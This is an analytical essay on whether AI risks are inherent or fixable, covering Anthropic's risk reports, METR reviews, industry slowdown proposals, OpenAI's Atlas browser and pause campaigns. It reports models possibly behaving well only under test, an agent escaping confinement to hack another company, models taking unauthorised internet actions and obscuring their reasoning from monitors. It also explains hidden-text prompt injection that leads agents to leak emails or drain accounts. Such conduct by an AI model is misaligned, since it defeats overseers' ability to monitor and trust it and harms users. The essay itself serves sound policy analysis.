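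Next, Anthropic tests its models against the thresholds. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security findings, says that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the results to show how capable they are. When tests saturate, outsiders can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

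The company then has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misalignment, the August report makes this argument through a series of claims, each with its likelihood estimated in words.

| Claim in the August 2026 report | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities that they conceal | Unlikely |
| The models have severe misalignment that affects their conduct everywhere and that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
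| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from reversible threats during internal use, if the misalignment were known or appeared only in some contexts | Likely |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from undiscovered misalignment that affects conduct everywhere | Somewhat likely |

The last row is the least reassuring because Anthropic would rate its own safeguards as only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model were thoroughly misaligned and nobody knew. Its case therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. The company supports that estimate with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones, and it rates each line as making the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, these could make a strong case if they do not share a weakness, but they might share one, because the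 report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If models behaved well only when they noticed a test, the company could have been wrong about both the earlier models and the current ones.

The last decision is what to do if safeguards fall short. Calvin says the third version of the policy abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues more generally that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works much better when the company is at the frontier. On that view, a company that stopped alone would lose its influence over the companies that continued.

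Without a commitment to stop, the framework is more thoroughly operational than before. Anthropic still assesses whether its safeguards are good enough, but no longer commits to stopping if they aren't. It may still halt or delay, and in Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange, Amodei cites the company's delay of Mythos, one of its most capable models, as a costly decision made for safety. But outsiders would find it easier to hold Anthropic to a commitment than to its past practice.

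Self-governance also relies on the company noticing its own lapses. According to the blog post, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous content, and as a result revised its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, and the operational label doesn't imply that companies never err, but the company had overestimated its safeguard for eleven months.

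### METR's reviews

Outside review is one way to test a developer's claim that it is managing its hazards. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models low as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training.

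The reason for the rating matters more than the rating itself. If a model is harmless because it lacks some ability, its harmlessness is not evidence that its safeguards would contain a more capable model. When a successor gains that ability, the protection disappears unless the safeguards have improved by then.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

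METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from two earlier models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited. Over the following year the models improved, and Anthropic raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". On automated research, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

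Reviewers can only partly make up for the public's lack of information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That may be a sound safety reason as well as a commercial one, but readers have to take more of the assessment on trust as a result.

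The October review undermines the claim that developers' current practices already keep the hazard under control. METR's findings do not show that the hazard is inherent, because a review of July's models could not rule out that better safeguards may work.

### The case for engineering, and a reply

Developers can appeal to history. Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and someone watching at the time might have concluded that high-pressure steam was too dangerous for ordinary use. Engineers studied the failures, and better steel, safety valves and regular inspection made explosions rare. Nobody abolished steam pressure. The hazard had looked inherent and was in large part operational. (Legislatures made many of the precautions compulsory, so the example supports the engineers better than it supports self-governance.)

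AI incidents also lead to specific fixes. Amazon introduced peer review after the Kiro outage. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. All four had happened in tests from one evaluation partner. Correcting the partner's misconfiguration prevents a repeat of the same accident, whatever was going on inside the model. Someone who calls the risk inherent and ignores such fixes is passing up an easy way to prevent harm.

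The reply is that the repair addresses only one route to the harm. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic acknowledges that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection does not explain its actions. The model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the episode is a poor guide to what customers would see. But isolating a model is a limited remedy when people buy it to act on live systems.

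Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents supports the same conclusion. It named motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it had already described in documents about earlier models. Knowing about these tendencies was evidently not enough to remove them. The August risk report also warns that relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger. By contrast, an engineer who learned why one boiler burst could usually apply the lesson to the next, because steam and steel kept behaving the same way.

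Even so, some safeguards carry over to new models. Access limits, monitoring and a second person's approval can all work on an untested model, until one arrives that can get around them. Lessons about a particular model's inclinations are less likely to apply to later ones. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction when he writes that Anthropic can probably succeed if safety mainly requires "operational excellence" and a company that cares, but that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond that.

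## Why developers sometimes call hazards inherent

By September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies were saying that safety work might not keep up with their own products. OpenAI had also said publicly that one flaw in its web browser would probably never be fully fixed. Both statements are hard to explain if companies gain only from calling risks fixable. Most of these speakers, though, said only that nobody had solved the problem yet, which is a weaker claim than calling the danger inherent and supports a different remedy.

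### The slowdown debate

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition about AI systems that do AI research. They warned that such systems could speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. The signatories included Dario Amodei and chief science officer Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition, but Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with it, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026).

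The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field, though they did not ask for a slowdown yet. They reasoned that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so the part of the danger they called hard to escape comes from the race. They also wanted time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, which would be pointless if care could not reduce the danger. In a personal comment, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, warned of a race towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to create better AI takes off like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. But he also thought that slowing down would give people time to make it go well.

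*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, makes a more technical argument. Developers train a model by repeating a simple optimisation step a vast number of times, so AI is "grown more than designed", and nobody can fully describe the resulting system. Developers can teach it values during training, but it will meet situations that training did not cover. Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of how a model will extend what it learned to those situations, and doubts that researchers can find one soon without help from more powerful AI.

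OpenAI therefore relies heavily on watching what its models do, mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. It tries not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

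Pachocki concluded from this that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This describes the hazard as unsolved rather than inherent. Pachocki calls the monitoring problems "not necessarily insurmountable" and recommends shared safety standards, with voluntary slowdowns until they exist. Part of the argument leans towards the inherent label, because developers will remain unsure how each new model will behave for as long as they grow models this way without a theory. But the hazard would then come from the training method, and a better method or theory could remove it.

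About a week later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said this did not mean halting training. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, researchers can reduce the danger but need more time to do it.

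In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the inherent label outright. He criticised people who imagine that building AI is like rolling dice, with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He accepted that the risks can never be zero, but wrote that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". In the terms of the worked example, he believes the irreducible risk, *f*, is above zero but low enough to live with. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders would struggle to hold the company to this, since Anthropic is the judge of what it believes.

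OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, came closest to calling a hazard inherent. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said that labs should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argued that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

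Altman and Brockman go further than MIRI in one respect, because they were worried about a superintelligence with the right goals, while MIRI's argument concerns one with the wrong goals. If they are correct, better alignment training would not be enough, because the danger comes from the gap between the system's intelligence and ours. They hedged the claim with "may", however, and would let the limits loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if labs would have to wait at each threshold, but the proposal restrains nobody until labs agree on a number and on who checks it.

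Pachocki had already suggested measuring perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction. Labs would agree not to go below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and listing the measure's drawbacks. Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by reward to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models more capable by putting more effort into that stage. Kaplan's case for restraint also rests on an unsolved problem, "our uncertainties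 about alignment".

It is convenient for a developer to call a danger "unsolved" rather than inherent, because a company that called it inherent would have to explain why it was still building the system. The developer can also use the word "unsolved" to justify extra time, shared standards and public money for research, while leaving the work with the companies that know the systems best.

### Flaws that sellers call unavoidable

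Developers have used stronger language about a more mundane problem, which security researchers call prompt injection. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, has an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. An attacker can hide commands in a page, perhaps as text that people cannot see, and the agent may obey them (Fortune, 2025). The attacker might get it to share the user's emails or drain a bank account. The attack works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of the page as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them.

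When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, its head of security, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injection as an unsolved problem. Two months later, OpenAI went further in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), writing that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post also explains how OpenAI uses an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The company expected its defences to "materially reduce real-world risk over time" (also quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*). OpenAI thus described some of the risk as permanent and the rest as something good security work could reduce.

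The claim that the problem is permanent is probably sincere. VentureBeat reports that security professionals had known this for years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government body with no commercial interest in browsers, also warned in December 2025 that the attack might never be fully preventable.

Even a true statement of this kind can excuse the seller. If nobody can fully prevent an attack, a company that failed to prevent one has not necessarily been careless. Blame then falls on the attacker, or on the customer who gave the agent access to a bank account. The Decoder objects to OpenAI's comparison with scams for this reason. It argues that people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can repair its agent, so the comparison shifts responsibility to users or suggests that they should put up with the flaw. The objection is sound on the question of repair, because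 users can keep an agent away from their bank but can't inspect text they can't see.

The excuse also leaves out the company's decision to sell the product. OpenAI cannot make every web page safe, but it can decide whether its agent may send money at all, and whether it must ask first. The more certain a company is that an attack will sometimes succeed, the stronger its reason to limit what a successful attack can do. *The Decoder* similarly concludes that agents are hard to justify for banking or confidential documents while the flaw remains. A company that honestly calls the flaw "unavoidable" would therefore permit its agent fewer tasks, or plainly warn users about the risk of permitting more.

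OpenAI has argued almost the opposite about false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. In "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, traced the problem to two causes, the first of which looks inherent. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model trained on only one mention of such a fact has little basis for a correct answer. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

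The other cause they give is a scoring practice. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that declines to answer when unsure. The researchers would subtract points for mistakes. If the instructions are to answer only when more than 90 percent sure, the test should deduct 9 points for a mistake. A model that is exactly 90 percent sure then has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 if it answers, the same as if it declines, and a less certain model would do better on average by declining.

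OpenAI concluded that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. On one set of short factual questions, an older model declined 1 percent of the time and answered wrongly 75 percent of the time. A newer model declined 52 percent of the time and answered wrongly 26 percent of the time, although the two got nearly the same share right. Customers may dislike an assistant that declines half their questions, so a company could still choose to tolerate errors it knows how to avoid.

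The contrast between the two flaws makes it less likely that OpenAI simply picks whichever label excuses it. "Unavoidable" would have been just as useful an excuse for false answers. (The explanation it gave was hardly painful, though, since it put much of the blame on tests that the whole field uses.)

### Do the speakers believe it?

Sincere belief would explain why developers accepted disadvantages in making some of these statements. Pachocki's publication of OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for rivals. Semafor reports that after an OpenAI agent escaped confinement and hacked another AI company in July, Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt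 very viscerally" and said that OpenAI had stopped training that model. Accepting a disadvantage makes a statement more believable, though how much more depends on what the speaker stood to gain elsewhere.

Critics can cite the companies' decision to keep building, but it is weak evidence of whether they are sincere. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no lab wants to slow down unless its rivals do too. Both sincere and insincere executives in that position would call for a joint slowdown and keep building in the meantime. A company gives stronger evidence of sincerity when it takes a step that it could have delayed until its rivals agreed, as Anthropic did with the evaluators.

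### Advertising power

A second explanation, often called doom marketing, is that warnings advertise the product, since people who hear that a model might overwhelm its makers may infer that it could also handle routine business tasks. This suspicion predates the slowdown debate. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay that compared future AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Quartz counted twelve times. Quartz found that the essay could be read as both a threat assessment and "a positioning statement". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

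Some critics make the broader charge that talk of extinction attracts money to AI companies and distracts from the harm their products do now, such as bias and loss of privacy. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated this charge as a formal argument whose conclusion follows if two premises are true. The first is that extinction talk has four effects, which they tested separately, and the second is that those effects distract from present harms.

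| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Does it happen? | Does extinction talk cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it does; ChatGPT's success explains both the money and the worry |
| Executives dominate policy debate and argue for self-regulation | Partly: academics, politicians and charities also signed the best-known warning | Executives' existing power explains it better, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down |
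| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | Limited evidence: Google publicly withdrew an image generator over present errors | Companies seem to use other methods, such as agreements that allegedly kept staff from warning regulators |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not: California passed laws on deepfakes | The evidence points the other way: its governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk |

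Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise. They argue that attention is not a fixed quantity, that a law dealing with present harms may reduce future ones too, and that a company that frightened legislators would risk more regulation. The researchers concede that extinction talk could cause some distraction, for example where the two kinds of risk call for different technical work, but they find the charge largely unsupported.

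The paper's argument is strongest on causation, because critics who point to rising investment seldom show that warnings produced it. Other parts are dated, because the evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and by September 2026 several chief executives were steering public debate towards future risks. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call for a pause in 2023, so not all the authors are disinterested. More importantly, the paper disputes the claim that extinction talk distracts people, but a company might profit from sounding powerful even if nobody was distracted.

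The markets offer only rough evidence about whether the warnings worked as marketing. Shares in AI companies fell in the week of the September warnings, according to Martin, which suggests the warnings were poor advertising. Two months later Anthropic completed what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, so the warnings had not deterred investors for long. Neither event isolates the effect of the warnings. Doom marketing also fails to explain the statement about prompt injection, because a company would not advertise that its browser can be tricked into following strangers' instructions.

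### Rules that burden rivals

The last explanation is that companies exaggerate a danger to get rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. In "Bootleggers and Baptists" (Regulation, 1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how such rules win support. Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons and please both groups. They did not need to cooperate with each other.

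In AI policy, people who fear extinction would be the Baptists, and a leading lab that expects to cope with regulation better than its rivals would be the bootlegger. The comparison is awkward when one person fits both roles. Amodei, for example, may fear what AI could do and also run a company that would do well under the rules he proposes. Yandle's theory explains why a law gets support but leaves open whether the law is good, so the Baptists could still have been right about alcohol.

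Some of Amodei's proposals could burden rivals. Anthropic has already accepted embedded evaluators, and he wants governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. A small lab would find the extra staff and paperwork harder to afford than Anthropic does. But someone who sincerely thought evaluators were necessary would ask for the same law, since an unsafe rival could endanger everyone.

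Who gains from a slowdown depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of the next. If a rule caps how capable a model may be, the leader reaches the cap first and the second lab catches up six months later. If the rule halves everyone's rate of progress, the second lab needs a year to reach the leader's current level, so the lead lasts twice as long. Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of progress, and he says coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman and Brockman's proposed thresholds are closer to a cap, which would stop the leader first. They could still favour rich labs, because a company can pass each threshold by demonstrating its safeguards, which takes money and a large safety team.

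Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, and objects to letting the industry police itself. One can take the warnings seriously without letting the companies write the rules. Regulatory capture is a bigger worry where the companies also choose the metric, as OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to do with perplexity, though Kaplan's criticism at least made perplexity's weaknesses public.

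On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. American antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they offer, and subscribers arguably lose something when the product they pay for improves more slowly. The plaintiffs would normally have to show that the companies actually agreed, since executives can favour the same policy without making a deal.

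Amodei had already written in his plan that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support, and he had asked for a narrow waiver of antitrust law for talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

If a court found an agreement, calling the danger inherent might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a defence. Competitors generally cannot decide for themselves to restrain a race they consider too dangerous, though Congress can restrain it by law.

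The alleged agreement would also have had an obvious weakness as a scheme to raise profits, because Zuckerberg had publicly declined to join a coordinated slowdown and customers who wanted faster progress could have switched to Meta.

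## What pause advocates gain from the inherent label, and what their proposals say

People who want to stop AI companies' products quote the warnings of the companies' own executives. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate to halt the construction of AI data centres. The bill's opening findings quote Elon Musk, who compared AI to "summoning the demon", and Dario Amodei, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Campaigners and their political allies gain from calling the danger inherent, but their proposals do so less often than the common account predicts.

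### What the label does for a campaign

Calling the risk inherent lets campaigners answer the developers' best argument, which is that better safety work will handle the problem. Campaigners who say that no available precautions would make superintelligence safe can welcome each safety improvement without changing their demand, while those who say only that companies are careless must respond to each improvement and may eventually have to concede.

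Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, used the inherent label when he introduced a bill in the British Parliament to stop the development of superintelligence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, drafted the bill. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI*, Sobel praised what AI could do for science and medicine, then said that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and "a force so uncontrollable" that building it in Britain would endanger national security. By using the label, Sobel could call for a ban on superintelligence while supporting the rest of the AI industry. Bills of this kind very rarely become law, so the bill's main use was presumably to persuade people.

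Campaigners can also use the label to make half-measures look futile. Legislators often respond to public alarm with a modest measure, such as an audit requirement. A group that wants a halt has reason to fear such a law, because voters may then assume that the matter is settled. The group's objection may be sound, since in the worked example better procedures did not make the activity worth permitting when *f* was 6 percent. The objection also serves the group's own interests, because a law that satisfied most of its supporters would leave it with less to do.

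A single demand helps keep supporters and donors united. "Stop until it is safe" is easier to remember, and to hold politicians to, than a list of amendments to a testing standard. If engineers could resolve a campaign's concerns one at a time, the campaign would have to keep redefining its purpose.

Some groups need donors less than others. The Future of Life Institute received a gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 valued at more than $600 million, so it depends less on winning over donors each year than a small group does. MIRI spent years on technical alignment research before announcing in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought the research very unlikely to succeed in time. An organisation that cared only about its funding could have kept promising results. (The move did bring MIRI a much larger audience.)

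Politicians gain attention. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, and takes the bill as a sign that he sees an audience for much more aggressive policy. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several possible 2028 presidential candidates had released AI plans by late September. Voters can easily tell a ban apart from the other plans. But in June Sanders had also proposed a publicly owned fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Wanting the public to have a stake in those companies suggests that he doesn't think everything they make is bound to end in disaster.

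### What it costs

A campaigner can prove that a company was careless by pointing to one badly configured permission. It is harder to show that no amount of care would have been enough, because the campaigner has to rule out precautions that nobody has tried yet. Campaigners must also convince people that someone could build superintelligence soon, since it does not exist.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) shows how a sceptic could use both difficulties. It argued in July 2025 that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, in part because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That claim is now out of date. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that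 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

Pause advocates can therefore argue much more easily that superintelligence may be near. Whether anyone could control it is a separate question, which a measurement of speed cannot settle. On that question the Brookings commentary was closer to the campaigners than its conclusion suggests, because it called the development of superintelligence "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on misalignment. (Meta gives money to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence its authors' findings.)

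Campaigners have less to prove if they make a weaker claim. Sobel called superintelligence uncontrollable, but in the same speech he also said that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". An opponent could refute this second claim by producing a method, and so far no one has. However, the weaker claim justifies a ban only until somebody finds a method.

The label can also lose a campaign allies, because many people who want AI regulated fear careless companies more than the technology. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding federal safety standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws. The signatories described the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential",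 but they based their case on companies' conduct, arguing that companies had released products that endangered users, had not been open about losing control of unreleased models, and could not be trusted to set their own rules.

The Future of Life Institute had twice organised calls for a halt, but it signed this letter too, so it evidently considers some partial measures worthwhile. The signatories called their requests a minimum, which let the institute support them without giving up its larger demand. It also gained partners who might not have signed a call to stop. An organisation that tests consumer products, for example, has members who use chatbots now, and a ban on a system that nobody has built would do little for them.

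A week later one of the other signatories, the Alliance for Secure AI, declined to endorse Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but thought that "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Steinhauser had himself called earlier that month for an enforceable deal between the United States and China to end their AI race. Other possible allies disagree more with pause advocates, such as the critics, mentioned by Axios, who dismiss talk of doom as industry hype.

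### The Future of Life Institute's letter and statement

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

They blamed an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. This places the danger partly in competition and partly in the training method. But they proposed that labs and outside experts spend a six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, that would make any system following them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This proposal would make little sense if no protocol could reduce the danger, so the letter rests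 mainly on the operational label.

The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months but did not explain what should happen if the protocols were not ready by then. Some of their worries also had little to do with safety engineering. They asked whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", which even a perfectly reliable system could do, and said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions.

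No leading lab paused, and companies have since released models far more capable than GPT-4. Critics can cite the absence of catastrophe as evidence against later warnings. However, the signatories did not predict when a catastrophe would happen, and a cautious threshold for pausing can be reasonable even if the next model turns out to be harmless.

In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement with a narrower target. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Because the prohibition could be lifted once both conditions were met, it is a moratorium. The conditions also imply that safe superintelligence may be possible, so the statement treats the danger as unsolved without calling it permanent.

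That wording helped attract an unusually wide range of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. People can sign the statement whether they think nobody will ever control a superintelligence, and so expect the halt to last forever, or expect a solution in ten years. The wording that allows this breadth is also vague, because it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus or how much public support is enough. Because the statement also requires public support, the halt would continue even after researchers had solved the technical problem if most people still did not want superintelligence.

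### MIRI's treaty

MIRI comes closest to the position commonly attributed to all pause advocates, but it too qualifies its claim. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". They attribute the danger to present methods and understanding, so they allow that a different method might be safe.

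The institute's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), makes the same allowance with the word "premature". The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that limited how many operations, or single arithmetical steps, anyone could use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and anyone training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to accept monitoring. Because the countries do not trust one another, they would track AI chips and verify how they were used. People could keep using existing AI applications that were safe.

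Researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so a fixed cap on computation would gradually stop working. MIRI would therefore also outlaw research that moves the field towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This restriction follows from the view that the danger lies in what people know how to build. If the danger lay in how companies run their models, inspectors could check the companies' procedures and leave the research alone.

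The halt would last until AI development could go ahead without the risks that prompted the halt, such as extinction, war between states and misuse. MIRI gives no end date. Its condition is also harder to meet than the Future of Life Institute's, at least as written, because a reliable way to align a superintelligence would not remove the risk of someone using one as a weapon.

### The data centre moratorium

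Sanders's March bill, which Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored in the House, is at the operational end of the range. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have very high-power server racks or certain kinds of liquid cooling.

Construction of data centres could resume once Congress had passed one or more laws that met certain conditions. The government would have to review and approve AI products before release, which is a form of licensing. The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and ensure that workers share in its gains. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and they would have to provide union jobs, receive no government subsidy and have the consent of nearby communities. One of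 the laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so in practice the halt would last until Congress decided to end it.

Legislators could meet these conditions without any advance in controlling AI. This fits Ocasio-Cortez's explanation in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, where she blamed surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills on "the absence of federal legislation to regulate AI". The release also contains a warning about an AI "that destroys the planet", and the bill's findings include Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe people out. But six of the ten business leaders and scientists in the first list of findings are there because of their statements or plans about replacing workers.

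The bill would leave a large gap as a response to an inherent danger, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. It makes more sense as a way to put pressure on Congress. More than 100 communities had already adopted local moratoriums by March, and the bill's conditions address the concerns of each group that dislikes data centres, whether about jobs, utility bills or the climate.

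The bill would address foreign competition by forbidding exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, so that an American halt would not simply move construction abroad. Many countries would find it hard to pass laws comparable to that list, so the export ban might outlast the moratorium at home.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a second, stricter bill on 3 September 2026. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, says the bill was introduced that day, but the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, called the legislation "forthcoming". The sponsors released the full text on 23 September, when Roll Call reported that the bill still had no number. *Sanders superintelligence ban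 would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) dates the formal introduction to 23 September. The Senate bill is now S. 5493.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined superintelligence as a system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covered any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which included overthrowing or undermining the American government.

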